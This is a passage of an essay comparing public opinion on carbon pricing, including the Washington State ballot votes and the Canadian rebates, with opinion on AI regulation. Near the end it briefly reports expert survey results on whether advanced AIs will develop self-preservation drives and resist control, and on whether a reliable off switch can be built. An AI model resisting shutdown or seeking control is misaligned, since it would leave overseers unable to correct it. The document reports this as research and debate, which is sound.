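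Average support was already 72.2, so it had limited room to rise. The nine policy questions also didn't require anyone to pay for anything. When the researchers let people plant real trees by doing a tedious task, no message increased the number of trees planted. Several reduced it, possibly because people had already run out of patience during the longer exercises.

Frightening or upsetting messages raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12 points, but lowered policy support among people who doubted climate change. A campaign that chose its messages by how widely people shared them would have picked one that put off the people it needed to win over.

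### Giving the money back

Economists have long hoped that cash payments would make carbon taxes popular. When the 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* summarised the evidence, only Canada and Switzerland had tried this, and the payments hadn't built much support in either country. The basic difficulty, according to the brief, is that people see higher fuel bills straight away, while the benefit of a safer climate comes much later. Rebates are supposed to add a benefit that people also see straight away.

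Canada's federal carbon tax began in April 2019, and about 80% of the households it covered got back more in rebates than they paid. Researchers surveyed the same people five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In Ontario, one of the provinces with the rebate, support for carbon pricing ended within two points of where it started. In Saskatchewan, support rose five points, to 32%.

Many people hadn't noticed the rebate, which the government paid as a credit on their tax returns, where it was easy to miss. Soon after the payments, 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. Saskatchewan residents guessed an average of C$268, when the true figure was C$444.

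The researchers then showed a random half of 605 people a tax form with their own rebate on it. This didn't raise support for the tax, though the margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 0.17 points on a four-point scale. People who saw the form became less likely to think that the rebate covered what the tax cost them, especially if they supported the Conservatives, who opposed the tax. That result only just passed the usual statistical threshold, so it could be a fluke.

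In Switzerland, the payment arrives as a discount on health insurance. It had existed for more than ten years, but 85% of people didn't know about it. The researchers asked half of their Swiss respondents to find their insurance form and look for the discount. Support for the existing tax was 0.19 points higher on a four-point scale among these respondents than among those who hadn't been asked. Support for raising the tax didn't clearly change. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the payments.

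These results seem to conflict with the 20-country survey, in which a video raised support for a carbon tax in Canada too. The results may differ because the video explained how the tax cuts emissions and why poorer people come out ahead, whereas the tax form only showed the amount of the rebate. A Conservative who assumed that the tax cost more than the rebate had no reason to change their mind on seeing that amount. This explanation is an inference, since nobody has tested the video and the tax form side by side.

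### Two votes in Washington State

National polls made a carbon tax look winnable. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, cite a 2016 survey in which 50% of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels, and one from 2018 in which 68% supported making fossil-fuel companies pay a carbon tax. Saying that companies would pay probably raised support in the second survey. Washington State also seemed a promising place to pass a carbon tax, because only nine states gave Hillary Clinton a higher share of the vote in 2016 (Climate XChange, *It's Ideology, Stupid*, 2019).

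Washington voted on a carbon tax that November and again two years later.

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after six months, rising slowly to $100 | $15 from 2020, rising by $2 a year |
| Use of the money | Lower sales and business taxes; payments to low-income workers | Mostly clean energy, clean air, water and forests |
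| Spending by supporters | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending by opponents | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Votes in favour | 40.8% | 43.4% |

The second campaign changed both the plan and the name. A month before the vote, Kaufman (2018), in *A Carbon Tax Under Real-World Constraints*, thought that spending the money on clean energy might prove more popular than the 2016 plan. The new measure did win a larger share of the vote, but by less than three percentage points. It was officially a "fee", though the Tax Foundation (2018) objected that it would work as a tax. Any votes the name won were too few to pass the measure.

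A carbon tax can lose even without a rich opponent. In 2016 supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents, yet they lost by a wider margin than in 2018, when opponents backed by oil companies outspent them by nearly two to one. The two plans and the two electorates were different, so this doesn't show that advertising is useless.

To find out why the polls had overestimated support so much, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people across the country during the 2018 campaign about the Washington carbon tax and 11 other environmental policies. Suppose people in other states gave the carbon tax 60% support and the other policies 65%, while similar people in Washington gave them 40% and 65%. Washingtonians would then support environmental policies in general as much as everyone else, but their support would be 20 points lower for the one policy they had heard campaigns about.

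The actual gap was also 20 points, and Anderson and colleagues attribute it to the campaigns. That is reasonable, but they surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out some other local reason for disliking this tax. Their sample also overestimated the vote for the carbon tax within Washington, even after they adjusted it to match the state's voters, although the same adjustment predicted the vote for Congress accurately. People who volunteer for online surveys may like carbon taxes more than other members of their party do.

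The tax would have cost the average person about $266 a year, and voters seem to have placed little value on what they would get in return, which helps explain why the average area voted no. But the cost was similar everywhere, so it can't explain why some areas opposed the tax far more than others. Ideology, measured by how each area voted on issues such as gun laws and the minimum wage, accounted for about 90% of those differences. That figure describes whole areas, so, like the averages in the German rating survey, it makes individuals look more predictable than they are.

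Anderson and colleagues forecast that the 2018 plan would have won 50.2% of the vote in Vermont, which doesn't let citizens put laws on the ballot, and lost everywhere else. In a 2022 version of the paper, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor forecast that neither plan would pass in any other state.

### How the parties moved apart

Americans haven't always voted on the environment along party lines. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of Californian ballots from the 1970s to the 1990s, which found that party was not an important influence on environmental votes. They also cite a study of the state's 2006 climate policy, which found that party was important. The earlier ballots were about other environmental problems, which may explain part of the difference. But a 2017 review by Egan and Mullin, which they also cite, found that the party gap on climate had widened over recent decades and that party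 had become the strongest influence on support for climate regulation.

Politicians' endorsements probably contributed. Yoram Bauman, the economist who led Washington's 2016 campaign, keeps a list of research, Standup Economist's *Papers about I-732 and state-level carbon taxes*. It includes an experiment that varied which party backed a climate policy. Democrats always supported the policy more than Republicans did, but the gap was larger when Democratic politicians endorsed it and Republican politicians opposed it than when the roles were reversed.

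The endorsements seem to have worked partly because people learned from them what others in their party thought. People who believed in climate change were affected too, and those who knew more about the policy were further apart in their views. Kahan and colleagues' example of the refinery worker would fit this pattern.

It is hard to design a policy that overcomes a division like this. Bauman's plan returned the money through tax cuts to attract moderates and conservatives. Conservative areas did prefer it to the 2018 plan, but only by 0.7 points, while liberal areas preferred the 2018 plan by 3.3 points. *It's Ideology, Stupid* (Marinescu, Anderson and Shor, 2019) concludes that campaigners in liberal states may do better to unite progressives than to court the other side.

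The Canadian surveys show how far party supporters can split over carbon pricing. In May 2020, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed it, compared with 13% of Conservative supporters, a gap of 68 points. In the summer of 2026, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the government has done too little about AI was 22 points. The countries and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that opinion on AI could become much more divided.

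### AI and climate on the five tests

Published comparisons of climate and AI opinion are rare and short. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, comparing it to the scepticism about climate science that has delayed climate policy, but adds that too much alarm could also do harm. To compare how the public thinks about the two subjects, we have to infer from separate studies that asked different questions in different years.

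| Test | Climate | AI | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Support for carbon pricing in Ontario hardly moved in 15 months | General views held steady for four months; opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points | General views last better than views on new projects |
| Robustness to wording | New reasons for the same policy made no reliable difference | Support for a temporary ban ranged from 21% to 63% | AI views may be easier to move |
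| Consistency across questions | Many want action and think the wealthy should fund it | The same | These views fit together, but don't show what people would pay themselves |
| Sensitivity to costs | Carbon taxes did well in national polls and lost twice in Washington | Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% after a warning about China | AI measures will probably lose support in a real campaign |
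| Match between danger and measure | Scientists agree on the cause, so a remedy is fairly easy to check | Experts disagree about the danger | Fewer mistakes are clear-cut |

The second row should be read with caution because the climate experiments changed the reason given for a policy, while the AI poll changed the alternatives people could choose. Climate opinion can shift too, since changing how the revenue is used moved support for a carbon tax by 25 points. Still, if Bernauer and McGrath are right that people resist new arguments about climate because they have already heard so many, arguments about AI should work better for now and become less effective as the debate goes on.

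Climate change and AI also both rank low among voters' priorities, even though climate change has been in the news for more than three decades. People can evidently consider a problem serious for that long without putting it first.

The costs of AI policy may be less visible than those of climate policy. Drivers notice a carbon tax whenever they buy fuel, whereas AI developers would pay for safety tests first, and customers might never notice their share. Climate surveys suggest that less visible costs increase support, because 66% of people in high-income countries supported compulsory, subsidised insulation of buildings, while only 36% supported a tax on fossil fuels. If so, Washington's carbon tax is too pessimistic a guide to how a law on AI testing would do. It may be a better guide to data centres, which people expect to pay for through their electricity bills.

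People also use AI directly, which could reduce their support for regulating it. In most of the high-income countries, regular drivers were less supportive of climate policies, and people with public transport nearby were more supportive. People who rely on AI to do their jobs may likewise become less supportive of limits on it. Haslberger and colleagues' ChatGPT users were less keen on limiting AI. But most heavy users in Annenberg's survey still opposed local data centres, so using a technology doesn't make people accept everything that comes with it.

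### What counts as a mistake when experts disagree

Researchers could mark Americans' answers about climate change like a school exam because scientists agree on the main facts. There is no such answer sheet for the largest dangers of AI. Field surveyed 111 people with postgraduate or professional experience of machine learning, or with published papers, and got these results:

| Statement | Experts who agreed |
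|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

The experts' answers tended to cluster around two views of AI, as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. The public describes AI in much the same two ways. Someone who compares AI to a hammer and someone who expects it to escape human control can therefore each find experts who agree with them, though the experts would give better reasons.

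The percentages are rough, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to try to do some of the same things, such as avoid being switched off. Learning about such ideas may make experts more worried, or experts who already think the worry is silly may not bother to read about it.

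In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly over forecasts and what would cause what, and rarely over present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system forever, and that a single failure could be final.

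Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions. One example is whether a friendship with a machine counts as real human connection. Someone who says it doesn't count is not making a factual mistake, and evidence about loneliness need not change their mind.

Researchers should therefore hesitate to call a fear of AI takeover a misconception. FrameWorks' list of expert ideas left out loss of control, but experts from the more worried half of Field's sample would probably have included it.

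Some mistakes don't depend on which experts are right. People can be wrong about what AI systems do today, which anyone can check. They can choose a measure that wouldn't help even if their fear were justified, as Elif did with her labels on AI-made pictures. They can also use bad reasoning to reach a view that some experts share, like the people who stopped fearing a takeover once they read that AI isn't conscious.

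Many of the voters who told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted a guaranteed off switch probably assumed that engineers could build one. Whether they can is an open question, and about a third of Field's experts think that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The assumption is therefore harder to call an error than the belief that spray cans cause global warming. A pollster could test how much voters' answers depend on it by telling a random half of the sample that experts disagree about whether a reliable switch is possible, then asking everyone whether companies should build the most powerful systems without one.
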